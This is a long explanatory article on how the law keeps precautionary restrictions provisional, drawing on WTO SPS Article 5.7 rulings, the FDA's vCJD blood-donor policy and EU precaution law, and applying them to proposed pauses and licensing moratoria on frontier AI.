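# Provisional restrictions on AI: research duties, periodic review and conditions for lifting

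## What it means for a precautionary restriction to be provisional

A precautionary restriction is a limit a government puts on an activity because it may cause serious harm, before the evidence settles whether it will. Governments have placed such restrictions on antibiotics in animal feed and on blood donation by people who had lived in Britain. Campaigners and some legislators now want similar restrictions on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The law often allows such a restriction only as a provisional measure. To keep it in place, the government must look for the missing evidence and review the restriction, and it must change or end the restriction when the evidence allows.

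These restrictions are based on the precautionary principle. In its best-known wording, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, traces the principle to German air-pollution law of the 1970s and finds no universally accepted definition. On the mildest reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction, while on the strictest it obliges the state to regulate until somebody proves that there is no hazard. Von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, argues that the principle lowers the threshold for action in practice, because politicians can no longer cite scientific disagreement to justify doing nothing.

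A ban on a proven poison is justified for as long as the finding behind it stands, but a precautionary restriction rests on a gap in knowledge, which people can close. A government that restricted an activity and then stopped looking for evidence would benefit from its own ignorance, since the less it learned, the longer the restriction could stay. A government that acts early, on a lower threshold of evidence, therefore takes on a duty to seek the missing evidence and reconsider the restriction. European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle* (2000) quotes a 1999 speech in which Romano Prodi, then President of the European Commission, described precaution as "provisional safety measures" for the time when scientific information is incomplete.

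Two documents describe the obligations that come with a provisional restriction. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) requires measures on food safety and animal and plant health to rest on science, but Article 5.7 allows provisional ones where the evidence is insufficient. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the European Union means to use the principle, and ties the duration of a provisional measure to the progress of knowledge rather than to a time limit.

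In an introduction reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), the WTO Secretariat warns that a health rule with no real health purpose makes a very effective trade barrier, and one that is hard to challenge because it is so technical. Trade lawyers therefore had a particular reason to care about a duty to research and review, which gives people disadvantaged by such a rule something to hold the government to.

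A restriction can be lifted while much uncertainty remains if the government only has to learn enough to compare the risk with its level of protection, meaning the degree of safety it has chosen to secure. This weakens the objection that a restriction lasting until the science is complete will last for ever, because science is never finished. Critics whom Bourguignon cites argue similarly that absolute certainty is out of reach, so the precautionary principle could apply to any activity. The objection does seem right against the most severe reading of the principle. Comparing the risk with the level of protection is also partly a political judgement, as the European Commission concedes, so it matters who makes the comparison.

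### Temporary, conditional or under review

The words "ban" and "pause" cover at least four legal arrangements, and people who argue about AI often run them together.

A permanent ban has no end written into it. A legislature can repeal it, like any other law, but no one is required to review it.

A restriction with a fixed end date contains a sunset clause, under which it lapses on that date unless somebody renews it. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, would have run through 31 December 1985. *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (Kouroutakis, 2022) distinguishes true sunset clauses, which provide for automatic expiry, from duration clauses. The twenty-year term in the Montreux Convention of 1936 was a minimum, and the convention did not lapse when the term ended.

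In March 2023 a well-known open letter asked AI laboratories to pause, for "at least 6 months", the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The words "at least" make six months a minimum, and the passage sets no maximum.

Other restrictions end or loosen once a condition is met. This condition is called a lifting criterion (or exit condition). Some criteria are easy to apply. Kouroutakis gives the example of a customs convention that ceases to have effect if it has fewer than five member states for twelve months in a row, which anyone can check by counting the members. Other criteria require judgment. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, includes in its findings the 2023 letter and a statement backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement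 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Somebody would have to judge whether the consensus was broad enough, and the statement as the bill quotes it doesn't say who.

Finally, a restriction may carry a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine the restriction by a date or after an event and leaves it in force meanwhile. (The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review Clauses in EU Legislation* (2018) uses the term more loosely, to cover reporting and evaluation duties as well.) If nobody acts, the restriction stays in force, whereas under a sunset clause it would expire.

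None of these devices makes a restriction provisional by itself. A sunset clause makes a restriction temporary, but the restriction can lapse on schedule without anyone having learned anything new, or a legislature can renew it on the same evidence as before. *Approach with Caution*, an article on emergency legislation and Covid-19, argues that without effective review a sunset clause can help emergency powers become normal ones. A restriction with no end date can still be provisional if research continues and its reviewers have the power to act on what they find.

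### A provisional measure that lasted more than twenty years

A provisional restriction can last a long time, as US rules on blood donation show. In 1996 the United Kingdom reported a new and always fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which people probably caught by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Nobody knew whether it could spread through blood. In November 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on what it called "Revised Precautionary Measures". Under this policy, people could not donate if they had spent enough time in the United Kingdom during the cattle epidemic. The policy later also excluded people who had spent time in much of the rest of Europe.

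The worry was justified, because British investigators documented four infections that probably came from transfusions, according to the FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2022). But the epidemic stayed small. British cases peaked at 28 in 2000 and then declined, and by April 2021 the worldwide total was 232, including four in the United States.

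An expert committee met several times between 1995 and 2015 to review the evidence. In 2020 the FDA dropped the blood donation restriction for most European countries, after a model that ranked countries by risk had placed most of the danger in the United Kingdom, Ireland and France. The model was of limited use for this decision because it compared countries with one another and did not estimate how many infections the policy was preventing. British regulators supplied better estimates, including a model suggesting that if Britain gave up its own precautions on plasma for transfusion, one or two additional people might fall ill over the next fifty years. The FDA checked and accepted the British work, and in May 2022 it removed the remaining geographic restrictions. Hundreds of thousands of people could give blood again, according to KSL's *No more mad cow worries, banned blood donors can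 give again*.

About twenty-two and a half years passed between the first guidance and the last change. Much of the delay came from the disease's slow onset. When Americans caught a related illness from contaminated growth hormone, symptoms first appeared an average of 28 years after treatment began, so regulators could have learned very little from a few years without cases after 1999. It is harder to say whether the restriction needed to last as long as it did. The agency disbanded its expert committee in 2016, six years before the last geographic restriction ended, and the studies that settled the question came from another country.

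### The working parts

A provisional restriction has six working parts. The blood-donor policy had some version of each, though not always by design.

| Part | What it settles | In the blood-donor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The power under which the authority acts, and the tests it must pass | Agency guidance, which recommends and does not bind |
| Research duty | Who has to seek the missing evidence | The agency built one model; British regulators built the decisive ones |
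| Review schedule | When, or after what event, someone re-examines the restriction | Committee meetings at intervals until 2015, then review by the agency |
| Lifting criteria | What has to be true for the restriction to end or loosen | In practice, models that showed little or no additional risk |
| Decision-maker | Who judges the evidence and has the power to act on it | The agency, with outside advice until 2016 |
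| Default | What happens if time runs out and nobody has decided | The restriction stays |

A weakness in one part of a provisional restriction can make another part ineffective. Without new research, a reviewer can only reread the same evidence. A lifting criterion is of little use if nobody has the authority to declare it met, and there is much less pressure to finish the research if the restriction stays in place by default.

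A restriction can also hinder the research duty by cutting off the evidence that would justify lifting it. Von Schomberg warns that categorical bans might jeopardise learning. Such bans remain possible in individual cases, but where lesser measures would be enough, von Schomberg's list includes monitoring and limited licences, which let information keep coming in. American regulators avoided this problem because Britain kept transfusing British blood and recording the consequences. A worldwide stop on AI development would leave no other country to learn from in this way, although researchers could still study existing models.

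### Pauses, licences and the AI frontier

An AI pause is a temporary stop on developing AI systems above a stated level of capability or training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). A licensing moratorium is a period in which an authority grants no licences for an activity that requires one.

A pause on training AI models and a moratorium on AI licences could halt the same project, but they start from opposite defaults. Without a licensing law, anyone may train a model unless a rule forbids it, so a pause has to create the prohibition and define whom it covers. A moratorium presupposes a licensing system, in which training is already forbidden without a licence and the authority only has to stop granting licences.

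The choice between a bare pause and a moratorium on new licences affects who does the research. The European Commission observes that prior approval reverses the burden of proof, so the law treats a product as dangerous until the business has done the scientific work to show that it is safe. An applicant waiting out a moratorium therefore has a reason to pay for that work, provided someone will eventually review it. A bare pause gives developers less incentive, so the statute has to assign the research to someone. When a pause ends, development is free again unless another rule has replaced it, whereas after a moratorium each developer still has to obtain a licence. A moratorium on new licences also leaves existing ones alone unless it provides otherwise, which benefits the companies that already hold them.

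Both instruments need a line between the systems they cover and the rest. The usual target is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count keep changing. A line at "more powerful than GPT-4" marked the frontier in early 2023 but would cover many ordinary models today. A line based on dangerous capabilities is hard to set in advance because, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop them. Laws often use training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

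A fixed compute threshold, however, becomes less strict as training methods improve. The same draft agreement reports that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold set just low enough to catch a dangerous capability today would have to drop to a ninth of its level within two years to still catch it. Unlike the blood-donor restriction, which stayed as strict as the regulators had left it, an AI restriction with a fixed compute threshold would weaken every month without anyone deciding that it should. Its reviewers would therefore have to consider whether to tighten it as well as whether to lift it.

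By late 2026, legislators were writing these choices into draft law. Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place, according to their September 2026 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill was unlikely to pass, according to Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), but Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports efforts to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper, discusses how states might leave such limits after agreeing to them.

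## The four conditions in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement sets four conditions for a provisional restriction. Judges at the World Trade Organization have applied them to Japanese rules on imported fruit and to Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef. The agreement may well not cover restrictions on AI, but the cases are useful to anyone drafting one because their outcomes depended on practical mistakes any government could make.

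A WTO dispute begins before a panel, which hears the evidence and can consult scientific experts. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body.

### The rule that Article 5.7 relaxes

Under Article 2.2, a government may not maintain a health restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 provides. Under Article 5.1, it must base the restriction on a risk assessment. For a plant pest, the assessors must name the pest and estimate how much harm it would do. They must also estimate how likely it is to arrive and spread, not just conclude that it might arrive. They must then estimate how the possible restrictions would change that likelihood.

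The word "sufficient" leaves governments more room than it seems to. In the WTO's *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the leading case on Article 5.7, the Appellate Body took it to require a rational relationship between the restriction and the evidence, which judges assess case by case. A government acting in good faith may follow a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected.

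Article 5.7 is for cases in which nobody can yet carry out an adequate risk assessment. A government may then restrict provisionally, on four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the restriction on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the restriction accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

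The government must meet the conditions on evidence and information when it adopts the restriction. The duties to research and review apply as long as it keeps the restriction in place.

Japan argued that a government should qualify for the exemption by meeting conditions 1 and 2 alone. The Appellate Body disagreed, because Article 2.2 refers to Article 5.7 as a whole, and held that a restriction that fails any of the four conditions is inconsistent with Article 5.7. It also held that, although Article 5.7 reflects the precautionary principle, a government cannot use that principle as a separate defence for breaching the agreement's other rules.

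Some restrictions qualify neither as ordinary measures nor as provisional ones. In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's beef hormones case, the European Union (then called the European Communities at the WTO) argued that if a measure is not based on a risk assessment, the evidence must be insufficient, so a provisional measure may be justified. The Appellate Body pointed out that this overlooks two possibilities, in which the government is not allowed to restrict at all.

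| State of the evidence | What the government may do |
|---|---|
| Enough for a risk assessment, which supports a restriction | Adopt an ordinary restriction |
| Enough for a risk assessment, which finds no risk or one within the chosen level of protection | Nothing |
| Some evidence of a risk, but too little for a risk assessment | Adopt a provisional restriction, then research and review |
| No pertinent information pointing to a risk | Nothing, even provisionally |

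### Insufficient evidence and uncertainty

The panel in the 1999 case did not have to decide what "insufficient" meant, because Japan had already failed to meet the conditions on research and review. The question came up in *Japan – Apples* (2003), which Prevost (2005) identifies as the first case on this "trigger" for Article 5.7.

Japan wanted to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It accepted American apples only from orchards that inspectors had checked three times a year and found free of the disease, and each orchard needed a disease-free 500-metre buffer zone. Exporters then had to treat the fruit with chlorine. Japan mainly argued that it had enough evidence to justify these requirements, but argued as a fallback that the evidence was insufficient and Article 5.7 therefore protected it.

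The WTO's Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, in either quantitative or qualitative terms. Japan lost on this test because people had studied and dealt with fire blight for some 200 years. The panel had also found a large body of good evidence that the chance of spreading the disease through mature, symptomless apples, the kind the United States normally exported, was negligible. The experts had "strong and increasing confidence" in this evidence.

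Japan replied that a question can remain open even after a great deal of research. It distinguished "new uncertainty", which arises when someone identifies a new risk, from "unresolved uncertainty", which remains after long study, and argued that Article 5.7 should cover both. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because the text refers to insufficient evidence, not uncertainty, and the two are not interchangeable. Scientists can know enough to call a risk very small and still be unsure about some of the ways it might arise.

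The Appellate Body of the WTO did accept, in Japan's favour, that evidence can be insufficient even when there is a lot of it, if the research has not produced reliable or conclusive results. The test is whether the evidence supports a risk assessment.

### The beef hormone ban

Europe had long banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth-promoting hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. The studies Europe had submitted showed a general risk of cancer but did not address the particular risk from residues in meat. The United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions, and the EU started 17 new studies.

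In 1999 an EU scientific committee concluded that all six hormones posed some risk to consumers, though the strength of the evidence varied. For five of them, it considered the information inadequate to complete a risk assessment. The committee reviewed these conclusions in 2000 and 2002 and kept them. In September 2003 the EU adopted a new directive. It banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β on the basis of a risk assessment, and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones: testosterone, progesterone, trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada did not accept this as a remedy and kept their sanctions, so the EU brought a WTO case against them.

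JECFA, an international expert committee on food additives, had already assessed all of these hormones. This made it hard for the EU to argue that there was too little evidence to assess them.

The panel accepted that evidence which was once sufficient can become insufficient as science advances, but it required a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". It also held that a government's level of protection does not affect whether the evidence is sufficient, reasoning that a country's willingness to run a risk doesn't change the size of the risk or the amount of evidence about it.

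The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning as too rigid. A government that wants more safety than the international standard provides may need to know things that the people who set the standard never investigated. If it wants to protect young children from any unnecessary hormone residue, for example, it needs good data on young children. The United States and Canada conceded at the hearing that the level of protection could help to frame the scope and methods of an assessment. But choosing a level of protection does not settle in advance whether the evidence is sufficient, which has to remain a "rigorous and objective" question. Otherwise, a government could announce that it tolerated no risk at all and then find every body of evidence insufficient.

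The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's "critical mass" test because its wording seemed to require a paradigm shift in the science, which was too much. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to rare paradigm shifts. Neither small advances at the margins nor the constant possibility of more research makes good evidence insufficient. But it is enough if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment. JECFA's work counted as evidence that an assessment was possible, but the EU could rebut it.

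One study shows how much the choice of test mattered. In 1994 Klein and colleagues published a method for measuring oestradiol that was 100 times more sensitive than older ones, and found much less of the hormone in children before puberty than scientists had assumed. If children make less of a hormone, the same residue in beef adds proportionally more. One of the panel's experts called the method a "quantum leap" and considered the existing data insufficient. Another expert, Boobis, objected that nobody had adequately validated it, but accepted that levels in boys were probably lower than previously thought, though not as low as Klein had reported.

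The panel dismissed the study because its method had not yet been validated and because it concerned oestradiol rather than any of the five hormones under the provisional ban. But the EU's committee had relied on uncertainty about children's own hormone production when it declined to set a safe threshold for any of the six hormones, and the Appellate Body held that the panel should have explored the connection between oestradiol and the other five. It also found that the panel had denied the EU due process by relying on two experts, including Boobis, whose institutional affiliation compromised their appointment.

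The Appellate Body agreed with Europe about the test and reversed the panel's finding against the provisional ban. But the facts were so contested that it made no finding of its own on whether the ban complied with Article 5.7.

A few months before the ruling, the legal scholar Lang (2008) criticized the "critical mass" test in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*. Lang thought the test would in effect rule out the use of Article 5.7 wherever someone had already carried out a risk assessment, and proposed that regulators should need only a good reason to doubt the evidence behind that assessment. The Appellate Body's test is close to Lang's proposal and resolves much of the criticism.

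Lang also worried about regulators who have no new data but lose confidence in an old assessment because critics have exposed its flaws. The 2008 report does not quite settle this. When the Appellate Body discusses evidence that has become insufficient, it refers to new evidence. Elsewhere it allows a government to act on a qualified and respected scientific "view" that puts into question the link between the evidence and the conclusions, and a good critique of an old assessment could be such a view.

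### Some evidence of a risk

To justify a restriction, a government needs some information that points to a possible risk, as well as a gap in the evidence. This information can come from international organisations or from other countries' restrictions, and the government's own restriction must have a rational and objective relationship to it. The WTO's Appellate Body has called Article 5.7 a "temporary 'safety valve'" for when there is some evidence of a risk but too little for a full assessment.

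None of the three appeals was decided on this condition, so it is hard to say how much information is enough. In the hormones case the EU cited its committee's opinions and the studies behind them, which is much more than most governments would have when they first act. Governments could act on less in an emergency, when the Appellate Body expects them to take provisional measures on "limited information". It would also consider the emergency when judging the later research and review.

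### Why Japan's fruit testing rule failed

Japan's rule on fruit varieties, the subject of the 1999 case, shows that a government can collect information for decades without learning what it needs to know.

Since 1950 Japan had banned imports of eight kinds of fruit and nuts from the United States and other places, because they could carry the codling moth. An exporting country could get the ban lifted for a product by proving that a treatment worked as well as the ban. In practice the treatment was fumigation with methyl bromide, sometimes combined with cold storage. But approval covered only the variety tested, so an exporter with approval for one variety of apple had to run more tests before it could sell another.

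The United States objected that variety made no difference. It told the panel that no country had ever had to change a treatment that worked for one variety to make it work for another. Japan had some studies in which results differed between varieties, but the panel's experts thought that leaks in the fumigation chamber, the ripeness of the fruit or experimental error could explain these differences just as well.

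Japan said it was meeting its research duty by accumulating experience, since it received another set of data each time an exporter applied for a new variety. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that Article 5.7 does not prescribe how to collect information or require any particular result. But the information has to be "germane" to the risk assessment, and Japan's was not. The exporters had designed their tests to satisfy the rule, and nobody had designed one to find out whether the rule was needed. Japan would therefore have learned little from further applications about whether variety affected the fumigation.

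The missing research would also have been fairly easy to do. According to the experts, varieties would differ mainly in how much of the gas the fruit absorbed. Researchers could measure this directly, without insects, as long as they controlled for factors such as storage time. Japan had one study of this kind on apples, but some of the fruit had been stored for one month and some for three, so the study could not isolate the effect of variety.

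The WTO's Appellate Body explained the research duty in more detail in 2008. From the day it adopts the restriction, a government must make its best efforts to fill the gaps in the evidence, through new research or by gathering information from elsewhere. It should be able to identify what information is missing and how it plans to get it. It doesn't have to predict the results or guarantee that the research will succeed. Japan would have failed this version of the test too, because it had never tried to answer the question on which its rule depended.

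### A reasonable period of time

By the appeal ruling in February 1999, Japan had gone about four years without the proper review that the SPS Agreement required, counting from 1 January 1995, when the Agreement came into force. The practice under review was older. Japan had been approving fruit variety by variety since 1969, when it let in a type of Hawaiian papaya, and had applied the practice to American products that can carry codling moth since 1978.

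The EU, a third party in the case, argued that four years was not unreasonable. Japan argued that the period should be long enough to build up knowledge through experience. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a reasonable period depends on the circumstances, including how hard it is to get the missing information and the nature of the restriction. It found that Japan had taken too long, since the information was relatively easy to get.

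The case does not establish four years as a general limit. By the same reasoning, regulators could reasonably take much longer over a disease that takes decades to show symptoms, such as vCJD in blood donors. A government that could answer its question within a single season has much less time.

The beef ban is a harder case. The EU still bans the five hormones, twenty-three years after it called the ban provisional. The Appellate Body had recommended new proceedings to decide whether the ban was lawful, but the EU and the United States settled in 2009 instead. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States scaled back its sanctions.

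No WTO tribunal has decided whether the EU's research and reviews since 2003 have been good enough, and the settlement removed the main reason to ask one. The EU could argue that some of the gaps take a long time to fill, since one it identified was the long latency of cancer. Its critics could answer that two decades is long enough for better measurement methods to have settled at least some of the questions about children. A tribunal would have to examine what the EU had done during that time, because the length of the ban alone does not decide the matter.

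### Who has to prove it

The cases differ on who bears the initial burden of proof. In the fruit case, the panel required the United States, as the complaining country, to first raise a presumption that Japan had not done its research and review, and then found that Japan had failed to rebut it. In *Japan – Apples*, the panel put the initial burden on Japan, which had invoked Article 5.7 only as a fallback. The WTO's Appellate Body noted that nobody had challenged that assignment of the burden on appeal.

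In the hormones case, the EU argued that Article 5.7 gives governments a right, so the countries challenging its ban should have to prove that the ban failed the conditions. The Appellate Body found that the panel had made mistakes in allocating the burden of proof. It still expected the EU, which claimed to have corrected an earlier breach, to explain how the new ban did so and to identify the gaps in the evidence that prevented it from completing a risk assessment. The panel was entitled to consider only the gaps the EU had named.

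So the formal burden of proof may fall on either side, depending on how the dispute arises. In practice, a government that cannot identify what is missing from its evidence will struggle to defend its measure, whichever side bears the burden.

A later dispute over Japanese food did not clear this up. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, South Korea banned some Japanese fish and required extra radiation tests on other products. In 2018 the panel in *Korea – Radionuclides* found that Korea had not met the conditions of Article 5.7. The Appellate Body set that finding aside in 2019 because Japan had made no claim under the article. Korea's restrictions stayed in force. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so its 2008 report remains its fullest account of the four conditions.

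### What happens after a breach

A government that breaches Article 5.7 loses the exemption and must meet the ordinary rule, which requires sufficient evidence and a risk assessment. The WTO then asks it to bring the restriction into line with the agreement. The government may be able to comply without withdrawing the restriction, but if it does nothing, the complaining country can impose trade sanctions, as the United States and Canada did over beef.

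Lang argues that this is the wrong consequence when the only failure is in the research or the review. Suppose a ministry restricts a product because of real evidence of danger, though too little for a risk assessment, and then neglects its research. The evidence is as strong as it was on the first day, yet the restriction has become unlawful. The restriction also now requires a risk assessment, which by assumption nobody can carry out.

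On Lang's alternative reading, a government may keep the restriction for as long as the evidence is insufficient, and research and review are separate duties that it takes on by restricting. If it neglects them, the breach is the neglect, and the remedy is to make it do the research. The wording gives Lang some support. Article 5.7 states in one sentence that a government "may" adopt provisional measures and in the next that it "shall" seek information and review them. The drafters could have joined the two with "provided that", and did not. (The panel in *EC – Biotech* called Article 5.7 a free-standing right but still treated all four requirements as conditions of it, as Lang reports.)

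Lang's reading would also help governments that lose disputes. In the fruit case, the panel examined research and review without first deciding whether the evidence was insufficient. Japan therefore couldn't tell whether better research would save its rule or whether Article 5.7 had never applied.

The United States had anticipated this kind of argument in the fruit case. It said that if research and review were not conditions of the exemption, Article 5.7 would be "drained of content", since a government could keep a provisional restriction forever. Lang replies that the government would still have to show that the evidence is insufficient and that some information points to a risk. To address weak enforcement of the research duty, Lang favours closer supervision of the research, though this might require new procedures at the WTO.

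In its 2008 report, the Appellate Body again treated research and review as conditions for keeping a restriction, rather than taking Lang's approach. It reasoned that the word "provisional" would lose its meaning if members did not make their best efforts to fill the gaps in the evidence.

Lang seems to have the stronger argument about the text, but the Appellate Body seems to have the stronger one about incentives. A government that likes its restriction has little reason to study it if the worst consequence is an order to do more research. Dropping a justified protection because officials were slow does real harm, but a grace period can reduce it. WTO procedure already gives a losing government a reasonable time to comply, which it could use to do the overdue research, though Lang points out that it is unclear whether late research would cure the breach.

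### Research that stays inconclusive

An honest government may identify the gaps in the evidence, pay for good studies, review the restriction on time, and still have no clear answer after ten years.

Article 5.7 does not make the restriction lapse at that point. It requires the government to seek information, and the WTO's Appellate Body does not expect the government to guarantee results. In *Japan – Apples*, the Appellate Body accepted that a much-studied question can still lack reliable evidence. Together, these rulings suggest that the restriction can stay for as long as an adequate assessment remains impossible and the government keeps seeking information. But the Appellate Body has never had to decide such a case, and it has also described the insufficiency of evidence as a "transitory" state, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that nobody can close.

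Lang considers the extreme case of "irreducible" uncertainty, which comes from the limits of risk assessment itself and which no further study would remove. WTO panels have shown little sympathy for such arguments. They have held that "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that remains because science can never prove a product harmless, does not by itself make evidence insufficient. Lang leaves open whether governments should be able to rely on irreducible uncertainty and calls the question heavily contested.

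The existing rules can handle many cases. If scientists can complete an adequate assessment and only some doubt remains, the ordinary rule applies. The government may still choose a strict level of protection and rely on uncertainties that the assessors acknowledge. If there is too much doubt for an adequate assessment, the evidence is insufficient and Article 5.7 continues to apply.

The Appellate Body expects a government to identify the steps it will take to fill the gap in the evidence. A government can't do this if nobody can describe a study that would help, even if it has good reason to worry about the risk and is willing to pay for any research proposed.

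## How European Union law keeps precautionary measures under review

In February 2000, two years after the European Union lost the first WTO case over hormone-treated beef, the European Commission published a Communication on how the EU would use the precautionary principle. The Communication is non-binding guidance, but EU legislators wrote parts of it into a binding food law in 2002, and judges have since used the Communication to test the Commission's own decisions.

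### The 2000 Communication

The European Commission lists six requirements for a precautionary restriction. It should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures, and authorities should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. The restriction must also be subject to review in light of new data, and it must be possible to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

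Authorities should keep the restriction for as long as the data remain "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and the authorities still consider the risk too high to impose on society. A provisional restriction can therefore end in two ways. Research may fill the gaps in the data, allowing authorities to carry out an ordinary risk assessment, which may well support a permanent restriction. Or the authorities may decide that the risk, though still uncertain, is now low enough to accept, which is roughly what the FDA did when it readmitted blood donors who had lived in Britain.

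How long a restriction lasts depends on the state of knowledge, not on a fixed date. The Commission accepts that authorities may sometimes have to change or abolish a measure by a particular deadline, but it does not treat the deadline as what makes the measure provisional.

Research must continue while a precautionary measure is in force, and scientists should monitor the measure regularly. The Commission interprets the "reasonable period" for review in Article 5.7 as the time needed to complete the scientific work and then evaluate the risk on the basis of that work. Authorities should not be able to excuse long delays by citing tight budgets or political priorities. A regulator could defend a ten-year restriction if the study it depends on takes ten years, but not if nobody has funded the study.

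Who produces the evidence depends on whether a product needs prior approval. If it does, as with pesticides, medicines and food additives, the burden of proof is on the company, and the authorities may allow the product only for testing until they can evaluate the risk to human health with enough certainty. Otherwise, consumers, citizens or public authorities may have to show that a product is dangerous. A precautionary measure can then shift the burden to the producer or importer, but the Commission wants authorities to decide this case by case. One of its reasons is that companies with money at stake should have the opportunity to pay for the research.

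### How it compares with Article 5.7

The Commission says its approach is compatible with WTO rules, but adds that "somewhat different principles" may apply in areas other than food and plant health, such as the environment.

| | Article 5.7 | The 2000 Communication |
|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | Insufficient for an adequate risk assessment | Insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain |
| Basis for acting | Available pertinent information | A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, giving reasonable grounds for concern |
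| Research | The government must seek the missing information | Research must continue, and authorities may assign it to companies |
| Review | Within a reasonable period | Periodically, as science advances, with no allowance for budgets or politics |
| Duration | Provisional, while the government meets all four conditions | While the data are inadequate and the authorities consider the risk too high |
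| Costs and benefits | Not mentioned | Authorities must examine them |
| Legal force | Binding on WTO members | Guidance |

Because the first row uses the word "uncertain", a restriction could follow the Commission's guidance and still breach WTO law. Since the Japanese apples case of 2003, uncertainty alone has not been enough under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement.

Assigning research to companies brings in money and expertise, but under Article 5.7 the duty remains the government's, as Japan found when it relied on data from fruit exporters.

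### From guidance to binding law

The European Parliament and Council wrote the precautionary principle into food law in *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), usually called the General Food Law. According to its preamble, appeals to the principle had created barriers to the movement of food within the EU, so the EU needed a uniform basis for using it.

Article 7 applies where an assessment of the available information has identified a possible harm to health but "scientific uncertainty persists". Authorities may then adopt provisional measures "pending further scientific information for a more comprehensive risk assessment". The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary.

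Authorities must also review the measures within a reasonable period. Article 7 gives more guidance than Article 5.7 because it ties the length of that period to the nature of the risk and the type of information needed. But it doesn't specify who must produce the information or what happens if the review is late.

In two leading 2017 judgments on Article 7, the EU's Court of Justice limited the precautionary measures member states could take. *Queisser Pharma* concerned a German ban on food supplements containing amino acids, from which companies could get only temporary exemptions. The court held that a country could not ban the whole group based on a risk analysis covering only some amino acids. It also could not require exemptions to be temporary when a substance's safety had been established.

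In *Fidenato*, Italy had banned a genetically modified maize that the EU had already assessed and authorised. Emergency measures against such products require an evident and serious risk, and the judges held that Italy could not avoid this test by relying on the lower threshold in Article 7.

An earlier judgment on mad cow disease, *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), requires the EU institutions to amend the rules if new information changes the perception of a risk or shows that milder measures could contain it.

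In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union restated that neither adopting nor relaxing a precautionary measure may depend on proof that there is no risk at all, because science can't generally provide such proof. A measure also may not rest on mere conjecture. An EU pause on AI that could end only once somebody had proved advanced AI harmless would be hard to defend under this case law.

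France has put the rule in its constitution. Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment, adopted in 2005, applies when serious and irreversible damage to the environment is possible but still scientifically uncertain. Public authorities must then have the risk assessed and adopt measures that are "provisoires et proportionnées". The official English translation renders "provisoires" as "temporary", but "provisional" is closer, since Article 5 sets no end date.

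The French rule is weaker than it seems. In 2011 France banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. Schuepbach Energy, an American company that had lost its exploration permits, complained that a permanent ban violated Article 5. In 2013 the Constitutional Council dismissed this argument as irrelevant and upheld the ban, giving little explanation. Perhaps the duty to act provisionally applies only when authorities act under Article 5, and the legislature can still ban something permanently on other grounds. If so, a government could avoid the duty to review by choosing a different justification.

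### The neonicotinoid pesticides

The EU's restrictions on neonicotinoids show what a review can do when it takes place. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. The growing plant absorbs the chemical, and some of it ends up in the pollen and nectar that bees eat.

Under EU law, nobody may sell a pesticide unless the EU has approved its active substance, and approvals last for a limited time. The EU approved the neonicotinoids clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid between 2006 and 2008. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of products containing them killed honeybee colonies in several countries. The Commission tightened the conditions of approval in 2010, and in 2011 it asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to re-examine the method for assessing risks to bees.

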